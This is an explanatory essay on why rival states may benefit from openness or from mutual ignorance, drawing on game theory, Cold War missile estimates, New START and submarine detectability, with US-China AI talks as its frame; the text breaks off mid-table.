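# Mutual ignorance and secret communication between rival states

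## Who is kept from knowing what: the basic ideas

The United States and China both face the risk that an artificial intelligence (AI) system acting on its own will start a cyberattack or disrupt critical infrastructure, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for cooperation*. In September 2026 their governments agreed to set up an incident channel, a standing line on which one government warns another of a serious accident or attack involving AI. A day after the White House announced the channel, President Donald Trump refused to combine the two countries' AI efforts, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

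Many rival states have wanted something from each other, such as a limit on arms or help against a shared danger, when neither could safely let the other know everything. How much they should know about each other is a separate question from whether they should talk in secret, though people use the word "secrecy" for both.

### Three kinds of not knowing

A state can hide facts from its rival, such as how well its AI systems perform or how long it would go on fighting over an island. Game theorists use the term "private information" for facts that one side knows about itself, such as its strength or its aims, and that the other cannot observe.

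Two rivals can also hide their dealings from their own publics, their allies and other states, which is called "secret communication". Its best-known form is the back channel, secret talks that governments hold alongside or instead of official ones. The two governments may be very frank with each other in these talks.

Mutual ignorance means that neither side knows some fact that matters to both, and both know this. Two states that keep secrets from each other are not mutually ignorant of those secrets, since each knows its own. But the two sets of secrets can together imply something neither state knows, such as which of them is ahead. The computer scientists Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, call knowledge of such a fact "distributed", meaning that someone who knew everything each side knows would know it. The rivals could settle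 who is ahead by talking, but they might need new research to learn whether an AI system far stronger than today's would stay under its makers' control, because pooling everything both states know might not answer that question.

A single arrangement can involve all of this at once. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that both governments openly announced the incident channel, along with what the White House calls a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". SI is the Trump administration's official name for AI. But the warnings sent through the channel may well stay confidential. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

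### Why rivals do not simply tell each other the truth

The political scientist Fearon (1995) gives the standard account in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War harms both sides, so two states in a dispute have a reason to share information and settle beforehand. But each also wants good terms, so it has a reason to exaggerate its strength or its willingness to fight. Sometimes a state instead conceals its capabilities because disclosure would expose it to attack or spoil its own first strike. In July 1914, Britain's willingness to fight was private information, and Fearon argues that German leaders misjudged it.

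If the rival governments had simply asked each other what they intended, the answers would have been cheap talk, messages that bind no one and that the sender loses nothing by sending. On July 18, 1914 the German secretary of state, Jagow, wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the warning had little effect in Berlin.

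Fearon uses a small model to show why states learn so little from such warnings. State A decides how much to take from state B, and B may first announce what it would fight for. If A took less after some announcements than after others, B would make whichever announcement led A to take least, whether or not B was willing to fight, so A would learn nothing from it. The result is specific to this setup. Fearon grants that cheap talk can matter in other kinds of bargaining, and that states which meet often enough over similar issues may have a reputation to protect.

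The incident channel has the same difficulty. A text from Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that a rival could easily misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as deliberate escalation. To be convincing, a message that the attack was an accident would have to include details that the other side could check, because a government that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident.

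A costly signal is an act that shows a state's intention because a state with other intentions would lose too much by doing it. Fearon's examples are mobilizing an army in a crisis, building weapons, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops in a foreign country and incurring audience costs, which are the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down from a public threat or promise. The acts that best distinguish resolute states from bluffing ones often create a real risk of war, and a state may accept that risk in order to be believed. Reassurance can work the same way. Scrapping the missiles a state would need for an attack is better evidence of its peaceful aims than a speech is.

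Rival states may also fail to reach a deal because of a commitment problem, which arises when both sides want the deal but at least one would later gain by breaking it. A rising state may sincerely promise a declining neighbor that it will never exploit its future strength, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is stronger. Fearon traces preventive wars between rational states to this problem. Powell (2006) distinguishes commitment problems from informational ones, which arise when states have private information and a reason to misstate it. Better knowledge of a rival's present strength may solve an informational problem, but it does little to solve a commitment problem, because both sides can already see that at least one of them will later gain by breaking the deal.

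### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Two states are each deciding whether to race toward a dangerous technology or hold back. In each cell below, the first number is state A's payoff and the second is state B's. The numbers are arbitrary, chosen to keep the sums easy.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

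If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A gets one point more by racing in either case, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back.

In a single round, A gains nothing by learning what B intends, since A will race regardless. When rounds repeat, A can respond tomorrow to what B does today, but only if A can see what B did. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, therefore examines the ability to tell cooperation from defection as one of the things cooperation between states depends on.

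Now add a disaster that costs each side 2 points, whoever causes it, and that comes whenever at least one state races.

**Stag hunt**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The name comes from Rousseau's image of hunters who can take a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, while any one of them can leave and catch a hare. A now does best by holding back if B holds back (3 against 2) and by racing if B races (0 against −1). Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. Holding back is then worth 3*p* − (1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 1, and racing is worth 2*p*, so A should hold back if *p* is above one half. A's best choice therefore depends on its evidence about B's intentions, which was useless to A in the single-round prisoner's dilemma.

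A shared disaster does not always have this effect. The result depends on *a*, the expected loss to each side when one state races, and *b*, the expected loss to each side when both do. With these payoffs, the game is a stag hunt only if *a* is more than 1, which wipes out the gain from racing alone, and *b* exceeds *a* by less than 1, so that it still pays to match a rival who races. If *a* is more than 1 and *b* exceeds *a* by more than 1, holding back is best whatever the rival does. If the disaster comes only when both race (*a* = 0, *b* = 2), a lone racer still gets 4 and the game becomes chicken, in which each side hopes the other will give way.

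Robert Jervis's 1978 article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* lists heavy losses from mutual non-cooperation and small gains from exploiting the other side among the conditions that make cooperation more likely. The gains from exploitation seem to deserve more attention, because the prospect of disaster produces a stag hunt only if a state that races and wins alone would end up worse off than if both states had held back.

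Both states must also believe the danger is real. A leader who thinks it is imaginary still faces the prisoner's dilemma and will race. A rival that knows this has reason to race too, even if it takes the danger seriously. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* reports that, on the day he ruled out cooperation with China, Trump likened fears about AI to climate change and other things he has called hoaxes.

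*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argues that both games are usually inadequate models of international conflict and that theorists should work on how states enforce agreements when no authority stands above them. The objection has some force, since real governments choose among many policies over many years. The two tables are better suited to the narrower task of showing when news about a rival would change what a state ought to do.

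### Why confirmations never produce common knowledge

Suppose both states do want to hold back, each on condition that the other does. It may not be enough that each knows the other's wish. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses write *Eφ* for "everyone knows *φ*" and *E*²*φ* for "everyone knows that everyone knows *φ*", and define common knowledge as the whole series:

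*Cφ* = *Eφ* and *E*²*φ* and *E*³*φ* and so on.

When two presidents sign a treaty side by side, the signing is close enough to common knowledge for ordinary purposes, because each sees the other sign and sees that the other is watching.

A puzzle about muddy children shows why it matters what people know about each other's knowledge. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Both therefore know that at least one child is muddy, but neither knows that the other knows it. Alice may be clean as far as she can tell, and then Bob would see no mud. Their father announces to them together that at least one of them is muddy, and asks whether either can prove that they are muddy themselves. Both say no. When he asks again, both say yes, because Alice has worked out that if she were clean, Bob would have known he was muddy the first time, and Bob has reasoned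 the same way about her. If the father had instead told each child this privately, it would not have helped them. A scientist who separately briefs two governments on the same danger may leave them in a similar position, with each informed but unaware that the other is.

Messages are a poor substitute for a public announcement. The classic demonstration is the coordinated-attack problem, or two generals problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray formalized in 1978. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), it was the first problem in distributed computing that anyone proved unsolvable. Two divisions of an army camp on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too, and they can communicate only by a messenger,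 whom the enemy may capture.

General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn, and it arrives. A does not know that it arrived, so A will not attack without a reply. B sends one, and it arrives. Now B does not know that the reply arrived, and B knows that A will not attack without it, so B needs a confirmation. Each delivery adds at most one level of "I know that you know", and the generals need infinitely many levels.

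The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some exchange of messages were enough to coordinate an attack, and take the one that needs the fewest deliveries. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals never attack alone, the other must attack even if the message is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that no exchange needs fewer deliveries. The generals also can't coordinate without any messages, because B would never hear of the plan. Halpern and Moses conclude that any procedure that rules out a lone attack also rules out a joint one, even when every message gets through.

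A more reliable line does not fully solve the problem. If every message is certain to arrive, but either at once or after a delay of *ε* seconds, and does not show when it was sent, each further level of "I know that you know" takes another *ε* seconds. The two sides can therefore never complete an endless series of levels. A shared clock and a time stamp on the message solve this version of the problem.

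For two governments, the attack might be a joint pause in a dangerous program, which each will begin only if certain that the other is beginning too. Calls over a hotline that can fail will never make them certain, and in practice rivals settle for less. Halpern and Moses point out that a procedure can make it highly probable that both sides will act if either does, provided messages are likely enough to arrive. If delivery is certain, both can act within an agreed window of time instead of at the same instant. But the generals in their analysis follow fixed orders, while a government makes a fresh choice and may hesitate simply because it expects the other to hesitate.

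Rivals also agree ahead of time, in person, on what each will do in an encounter. Rules for ships and aircraft work much like a red light, whose meaning drivers do not need to confirm with one another. The American and Chinese militaries reviewed such rules in Shanghai in November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). These meetings take place under a 1998 agreement, but politics can interrupt them. They stopped in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

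### The positions

Advocates of openness argue that rival states miscalculate less and have less to fear when they can see each other's strength and aims. Defenders of mutual ignorance reply that some facts are harmful for rivals to know, and that learning who leads a race may make both sides more reckless. Supporters of limited disclosure want each state to reveal enough to show that it is keeping an agreement, but nothing an attacker could use.

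The debate over secret talks concerns what outsiders know. Supporters argue that leaders can discuss concessions in private that would be too risky to propose in public. Critics reply that a promise nobody else heard is easy to deny, and that allies and voters may be bound by bargains they had no chance to oppose.

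## The case for openness between rivals

Two governments may both be willing to settle a dispute, or to stop adding to their arsenals, and still fight or arm because neither knows the other's strength or aims. A government that cannot count its rival's missiles has to guess, and a cautious one guesses high and builds weapons accordingly. The rival sees those weapons and does the same. Better information about strength and aims might let both stop building, or settle their dispute, even if they remain enemies.

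### When rivals disagree about who would win

In Fearon's bargaining model, a mistake about strength can produce a war that leaves both sides worse off. States A and B are dividing something worth 1, such as a disputed territory. If they fight, the winner takes everything, but the war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Suppose A has a 0.6 probability of winning. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting.

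If A wins with probability *p* and war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, both sides do better under any split that gives A between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> than by fighting. Such splits exist whenever war costs anything, provided that leaders do not enjoy gambling and the prize is divisible. Fearon thinks few disputes are truly indivisible, since states can usually add money or concessions on other issues to a deal.

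Now suppose B puts A's chance of winning at only 0.35. B expects 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 from a war, so it will concede at most 0.45. A will not take less than 0.5, so no deal is possible. This happens whenever A's estimate of its own chances exceeds B's estimate of them by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Here the gap is 0.25 and the combined losses are 0.2. If each side instead lost 0.15 by fighting, A would accept as little as 0.45 and B would concede up to 0.5, so they could reach a deal despite the same misjudgment.

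Rational governments with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so Fearon traces such disagreements to private information. A cannot end this disagreement by describing the forces that B has underrated. That would be cheap talk, because an A whose real chance of winning was 0.35 would say the same thing to get up to 0.7 instead of 0.45.

Evidence might persuade B where words fail, but revealing it can give away a military advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had the better intelligence service and knew how much its army had improved. Fearon writes that almost all historians who have examined the case closely think Japan would have compromised if Russia had. But to show the Russians why they might lose, Japan would have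 had to reveal how it planned to fight, which would have made winning harder.

Rivals can also agree about the odds and still fight, because one does not know how much war would harm the other. In this example, A's chance of winning is still 0.6, and A makes one demand that B must accept or fight over. A thinks war is equally likely to do B 0.1 or 0.35 of harm. B would accept a demand for 0.7 in either case, but would accept a demand for 0.95 only if the harm were 0.35. War is worth 0.5 to A, so the larger demand brings A 0.725 on average, and A does better by making it despite the even chance of war. If A knew how much war would harm B, it would demand exactly as much as B would accept, and there would be no war. But a B that would suffer the greater harm may prefer to keep A guessing, since it keeps 0.3 if A makes the smaller demand and only 0.05 if A knows the truth.

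### How much trust restraint requires

Even a state that knows exactly what weapons its rival has may not know what the rival wants. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) studies how such states can reassure each other. In his account, a rival may be a security-seeker, which prefers to return restraint, or an expansionist, which prefers to exploit it. Trust is the probability a state assigns to its rival being a security-seeker.

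Suppose that a security-seeking state gets 4 points from mutual restraint, −6 from restraint against an arming rival, 3 from arming against a restrained rival, and 0 from mutual arming. If *t* is the probability that the rival will reciprocate restraint, holding back is worth 4*t* − 6(1 − *t*), or 10*t* − 6, and arming is worth 3*t*. Holding back is therefore better only if *t* is above 6/7, or about 86%, so two peaceful states that are each 80% sure the other will reciprocate restraint will both arm. The threshold is high because arming against a peaceful rival loses only 1 point, while trusting a hostile one loses 6.

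A costly signal can raise a rival's trust above the threshold. Suppose a security-seeker would scrap a class of missiles with probability 0.8 and an expansionist with probability 0.1. A rival that began at 50% trust should move to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%, after seeing the missiles scrapped. If expansionists would scrap them with probability 0.4, the same act would raise trust only to 67%, and the rival would continue arming. In the late 1980s, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's steps to disengage from Europe, many of them unilateral, eventually persuaded even very suspicious Western observers.

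The first gesture is risky, and a state that distrusts its rival may not dare to make it. Kydd's solution is to start with a smaller one. Suppose the two states first play a trial round at 70% of the full stakes, with trust at 50%, and an expansionist has the same payoffs as a security-seeker but with the 4 and the 3 exchanged. A security-seeker that holds back in the trial expects to lose 0.7 in that round. It has a 50% chance of meeting another security-seeker and earning 4 in the next round, which adds 2 on average and brings its total to 1.3. Arming in the trial would earn it only 1.05 and end the chance of cooperation. An expansionist gets 1.4 by arming at once and only 0.95 by posing as peaceful in order to cheat later. The two types therefore act differently in the trial, and each state learns which type its rival is. In a trial at 30% of the stakes the expansionist would pose as peaceful,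 and at full stakes the security-seeker would arm.

Kydd later concluded that security-seekers can always find a suitable first step, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". This is mathematically correct, but the range of suitable steps can be very narrow. At 50% trust, any first step between 57% and 80% of the full stakes separates the two types. At 20% trust, the step has to be between 16% and about 17.4%, and no government could measure it that precisely.

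Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played for up to about two dollars a round. Each player knew whether they were peaceful themselves, but only the odds that the other was. As Kydd predicts, peaceful pairs cooperated most often after a trial round with intermediate stakes. But when the initial chance that the other player was peaceful was only one in three, peaceful pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time even at those stakes. Students in a laboratory are a poor stand-in for a cabinet, but Yoder and Haynes chose conditions that favored cooperation, so the shortfall counts against the more hopeful reading of Kydd.

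### The missile gap

American estimates of Soviet missiles around 1960 show what a government may do when it cannot see its rival's weapons. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that it had organized mass production of ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a once-secret history of the episode by two CIA analysts, reports that a CIA paper of June 1959 accepted this claim as fact. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor.

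The agencies had very little evidence. According to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, a joint intelligence estimate of August 1960, they could not positively identify a single operational launch site outside the known test range. They still offered figures for mid-1963: the Army and Navy thought a program of 200 launchers most likely, the director of central intelligence 400 and the Air Force 700. Lacking facts, they relied on beliefs about Soviet aims. The Air Force's intelligence chief expected so many launchers because he thought Moscow wanted military superiority, not just deterrence.

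By September 1961 the Americans had much better evidence, including photographs from the first Corona reconnaissance satellites. A memorandum of September 6 in the State Department's published records calls the June figure of 50–100 launchers "probably too high". Later that month, the estimate printed in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) put the number at 10–25. The Air Force dissented, putting it at about 50.

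**Soviet ICBM launchers: American estimates and the actual number**

| | Estimate of February 1960 | Estimate of September 1961 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | – | 4 |
| 1961 | 140–200 (midyear) | 10–25 (September) | 4 (midyear) |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | – | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 75–125 | 91 |

The last row may be the best evidence for openness. Once analysts knew what the Soviet Union had, they could also forecast fairly well what it would build next. Until then, ignorance had been expensive. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a later CIA study by Bird and Bird, says the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic attack programs at once. It calls the missile gap a product of ignorance and adds that the real gap favored the United States.

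Parkinson and Potter say that spies and intercepted communications, as well as satellites, helped to settle the question. A bigger problem for advocates of openness is that the Soviet government had not chosen to be open. Khrushchev wanted the Americans to overestimate him, and the new estimate exposed his bluff as a crisis over Berlin was nearing its peak. The correction did not stop the American buildup, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s. Some of the September estimate was also not reassuring, because American intelligence was now more confident that the Soviet Union had 250–300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe.

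### What New START let each side see

Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, therefore required each country to admit the other's inspectors. It took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Twice a year the two governments exchanged data on how many missiles, launchers and bombers they had and where they kept them. Between exchanges, they notified each other when a weapon moved or changed status.

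Each side could also make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile, and the hosts opened it so the inspectors could count its warheads. Such spot checks can deter cheating without covering everything. If a tenth of a country's missiles carried illegal extra warheads, ten random choices would find at least one about 65% of the time. By early 2023, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

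The inspections had stopped by then. Both governments paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, objecting that American inspectors would visit bases that Ukraine was attacking with Western help. Russia said it would stay within the numerical limits but stopped supplying data, and the United States then withheld its own data and notifications. The disclosures ended when relations were at their worst and each side had the most reason to want them.

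The treaty expired on February 5, 2026 without a successor. Putin had offered the previous September to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments signed nothing, and on the day the treaty expired he called for a new one instead. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said a few days later that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. Each side was left to check the other's compliance by national technical means, its own satellites and sensors. A separate 1988 agreement still provided for notice of ballistic missile launches. But both countries have missiles that carry fewer warheads than they could, so either might add hundreds of warheads without building a new missile, and the other would again have to guess how many it had deployed.

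### Rivals whose aims conflict

Trachtenberg (2025), a former US deputy under secretary of defense, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that better information would not help much. He thinks that Russia and China want to overturn the international order that the United States wants to preserve, that seeing more of one another's weapons will not change this, and that talks may only reveal more disagreements. He favors keeping lines of communication open but expects nothing from negotiation. His main historical example is the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. American officials hoped it would restrain the Soviet offensive buildup, but the largest buildup of heavy Soviet missiles came afterwards.

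Conflicting aims do not by themselves rule out a deal, however. In Fearon's model, every gain for A is a loss for B, yet there are still splits that both prefer to war. Rivals in an arms race can also both benefit from a deal. If A and B each spend 0.05 on new missiles and A's chance of winning stays at 0.6, both are poorer and neither is more likely to win. Both have a reason to avoid that expense, but each will hold back only if it can see that the other is doing so.

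Governments have also made arms agreements for openly competitive reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* lists military advantage as one of three motives for such agreements, along with disarmament and stability. Its example is the naval limits between the world wars, when Britain and the United States held Japan to six tons of warships for every ten of theirs. Japan later cheated. Trachtenberg's own claim that the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty to hold back American technology suggests that a treaty may be worth signing even for a hostile state. The missile gap supports the same conclusion, because the American estimate of Soviet launchers fell from 50–100 to 10–25 between June and September 1961, although Soviet aims had not changed.

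Trachtenberg's argument is stronger when he discusses Soviet and Russian cheating. Inspectors may catch a violation, but they cannot make the violator stop. A state that expects to win a race may also prefer to compete.

Full information can also fail to prevent war when striking first brings a large advantage. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first and 0.45 if B did. Allowing for losses from war, A needs at least 0.65 of what is in dispute to keep the peace, but B will concede at most 0.55. Even if both know all of this, any split leaves at least one of them better off attacking. Fearon doubts that leaders often face such an extreme case, and finds that even those of July 1914 did not reason this way. He thinks first-strike advantages are more likely to narrow the range of workable deals and so make other problems harder to solve. Openness would narrow that range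 further if what one side learned about the other's bases made a surprise attack more likely to succeed.

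## The case for leaving both sides uninformed

Defenders of mutual ignorance claim that it can leave both rivals better off. Although a person acting alone never loses by receiving free information, rivals can, because each responds to what the other knows.

### How a player can lose by learning

A farmer who hears a weather forecast can ignore it and plant what she would have planted anyway, so the forecast cannot leave her worse off on average. The statistician David Blackwell proved more generally that adding noise to what a lone decision-maker observes never improves the result she can expect.

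A rival, unlike the weather, might react to what the other side has learned. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of two competing firms. Suppose that production costs nothing and the price is 12 minus the firms' total output. If neither firm sees the other's choice, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If firm B sees firm A's output before choosing its own, A makes 6 units. B's best reply is to make 3, so A earns 18 and B only 9. B would like to ignore what it saw and make 4 units, but A knows that B would then earn only 8.

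Both players can end up worse off when one of them gets information. Suppose someone draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. A names a color aloud, and then B does. If only one player is right, that player gets 6. If both are right, they get 2 each, and a wrong answer earns nothing. When neither has seen the card, B does best to name the color that A did not, and each gets 3 on average. When A has seen the card and B knows this, A names the true color, B copies it, and each gets 2. A gains from looking only if B doesn't know, because B then still names the other color and A gets 6. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir published a similar game in 1990.

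Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997) show in *'I Don't Want to Know!'* that information can help every player, only the one who receives it, only the one who does not, or nobody. The exception is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, provided the players start with the same beliefs. Ignorance therefore cannot benefit both rivals unless they can both lose, as two nuclear powers can.

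New scientific knowledge can have the same effect. Fleischman (2024), in *The 'knowledge curse'*, describes work by the economists Kaushik Basu and Jörgen Weibull, who found that a discovery can leave self-interested players worse off even if they only learn more about the payoffs of their existing options.

### A bargain that early news destroys

Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two rivals gets a prize of 10, and each values an amount *x* at √*x*. If they agree beforehand to split the prize, each gets 5, which it values at √5, or 2.24. If they leave it to the coin, each has an even chance of getting 10 or nothing, for an expected value of only 1.58. Both prefer to split. But if they learn the result before they have agreed, the winner will refuse. To keep the result secret until they had signed, each would give up as much as 2.5 of its 5, because the remaining 2.5 would still be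 worth 1.58, the same as the gamble.

This is the Hirshleifer effect. In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer considered traders whose future supplies of corn depend on uncertain conditions such as the weather. Before they know the outcome, they can insure one another by trading. He concluded that cautious traders would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal the outcome before they had traded, because early news would prevent them from insuring one another, while later news would not.

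Two states that share an unexplored seabed are in a similar position. While neither knows which side has oil, both may agree to split whatever is there. But Hirshleifer assumed that people keep their contracts, whereas a state with oil on its side may break the agreement once drilling starts. This is the commitment problem again. The states could reduce the temptation by dividing the seabed into many alternating plots at the outset, so that neither has to hand anything over later.

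Early news may also be useful, since both states might learn from a survey where to drill. Hirshleifer accepts that such gains must be weighed against the lost insurance. In the coin-toss example, they would have to double the winner's prize to 20 before the gamble was worth as much as splitting the original 10.

### Submarines that the other side cannot find

Suppose two states each keep nuclear missiles on submarines. If neither can find the other's submarines, a first strike leaves the victim able to retaliate, and both sides lose 10. If both wait, each gets 0. If the rival strikes, a state loses 10 whatever it does, so it never does better by striking. The payoffs change if both know where all the submarines are.

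**Payoffs when both sides know the submarines' positions**

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −8, 1 |
| **A strikes** | 1, −8 | −5, −5 |

A does better by striking, whether B strikes (−5 rather than −8) or not (1 rather than 0), and the same is true for B. Both therefore strike and end at −5, although both would have been at 0 had they known less.

Real sensors would leave some doubt. Suppose there is a probability *q* that both sides have found every submarine, and that otherwise each side loses 10 if either strikes. Striking a rival that waits is then worth *q* − 10(1 − *q*), or 11*q* − 10, which is positive only if *q* is above 10/11, or about 91%. Fear of being struck lowers this threshold to 5/7, or about 71%, if A thinks B is as likely to strike as not.

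Each navy knows where its own submarines are, so their positions are private information. Their mutual ignorance is about whether a first strike would work. B knows which of A's submarines it has found but not whether it has missed any, while A knows how many it has at sea but not how many B has found.

The United States, Russia and China all rely on this uncertainty. Stefanick explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) that American missile submarines patrol alone across tens of millions of square kilometers of the Atlantic and Pacific, where even finding one is impractical. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect and have to leave from ports near American allies, so they stay closer to home, in waters that their own ships, aircraft and attack submarines can defend.

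### Will new sensors find them?

*Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?*, a 2020 study from the Australian National University, looked 30 years ahead and concluded that the advantages of missile submarines were "likely to evaporate". City St George's, a university in London, published a similar forecast in September 2025, suggesting that by the 2030s AI and networks of sensors on ships, aircraft and drones might make the oceans as transparent as radar made the skies.

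Asia Times reports a still bolder claim from Chinese articles, that a system could cut enemy submarines' chance of survival to 5%. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, reply that such a system would need several connected layers of sensors and presumably a great deal of data on the submarines' signatures. Even a 5% survival rate might not make a first strike attractive. If a state had ten submarines at sea and each had an independent 5% chance of surviving, the attacker would destroy all ten only about 60% of the time, which is below both thresholds in the example. A smaller fleet would be in more danger, since an attacker facing five submarines would destroy them all about 77% of the time.

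The most recent research casts more doubt on the idea that the oceans will become transparent. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only one of the proposed advances, using AI to process passive sonar data, would improve detection, and only gradually. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. In Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), Bruce Jones and David Victor also conclude that physics, for now, keeps the seas "far from transparent". Jones told Newsweek that physics also limits the range, speed and long-distance communication of underwater drones (O'Connor, 2026, *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*), so they are no easy solution.

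Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain survivable for at least 20 years. Searchers must pick out several submarines amid background noise, jamming and decoys, and track them through a long crisis. Submarines have become so quiet that the range of passive detection seems to be shrinking despite better sonar. He also points out that a navy can more easily use new sensors to protect its own submarines near home than to hunt a distant rival's.

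This evidence favors the submarines for now. The longer forecasts are less certain, because AI may speed up sensor research as well as the processing of sensor data. Stefanick's point about home waters would still hold in that case, provided both sides had access to the advances.

Submarines are much easier to find in port or on the surface. Military Times' *US Navy fears ballistic missile subs can be hit by drones* (2026) reports that the US Navy is looking for ways to defend them there against drones, mines and anti-tank rockets. Ukraine says that in 2025 it damaged a Russian submarine in the port of Novorossiysk with an underwater drone. Deterrence can survive this exposure as long as enough other submarines remain hidden at sea.

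### Deliberate doubt about weapons

A state can also create doubt on purpose. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a strong state A deciding whether to attack a weaker state B, which may or may not have built advanced weapons. A may be a hawk that attacks in any case, a dove that does not attack, or an opportunist that would attack B if it knew B was unarmed but would usually leave an armed B alone. B does not know which type it faces.

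Suppose B would lose 10 if attacked, or 6 if it were armed. A weapons program costs B 1 and succeeds half the time. A is a hawk with probability 0.2, a dove with probability 0.2 and an opportunist with probability 0.6. If inspectors always reveal whether B is armed, both hawks and opportunists attack an unarmed B, which therefore faces attack with probability 0.8 and expects to lose 8. Only hawks attack an armed B, which expects to lose 1.2. The program therefore reduces B's expected loss by 3.4, more than three times what it costs, so B will try to arm.

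If nobody inspects, A cannot treat an armed B differently from an unarmed one. Weapons then help B only if A attacks, in which case they reduce B's loss by 4, so it is worth building them only if an attack is more likely than not. A's doubt already gives an unarmed B some protection, so B has less reason to arm. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt". They give Israel, which does not openly acknowledge having nuclear weapons, as an example of an armed state that may gain from ambiguity, and Saddam Hussein's Iraq in the late 1990s as an example of an unarmed one.

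Strong states can gain from the doubt too. Hawks and doves would act the same way whatever an inspection showed, so they are never worse off without one and often benefit because B is less likely to arm. Opportunists lose information they would have used. All of them still prefer doubt if weapons programs are expensive enough for doubt to strongly discourage B from arming. But if a program costs so much that B would not arm even under inspection, A gains nothing by leaving B's weapons hidden.

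Doubt also leads some of the bolder opportunists to attack an armed B that they would have left alone had they known it was armed, and B may lose more from these attacks than it gains from deterring others. The model also has an equilibrium in which B always reveals its weapons, so ambiguity can reduce arming, but rivals will not necessarily adopt it.

### The temptation to look

Even when both rivals are better off ignorant, each may gain by being the only one to learn the fact. *Informational Aspects of Conflict* (Wärneryd, 2010) studies contests over a prize of uncertain value, in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Such a contest might describe two states competing for a territory or an AI technology whose worth neither knows.

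If a prize is equally likely to be worth 4 or 16 and neither side knows which, each side spends 2.5 and expects a net gain of 2.5. If only A learns the value, and B knows that A has learned it, A spends 0.75 when the prize is worth 4 and 3.75 when it is worth 16, while B spends 2.25 either way. B wins about 56% of the time, but it wins more often when the prize is worth 4 than when it is worth 16.

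**Expected net gains in a contest over an uncertain prize**

| | B stays ignorant | B learns the value |
|---|---|---|
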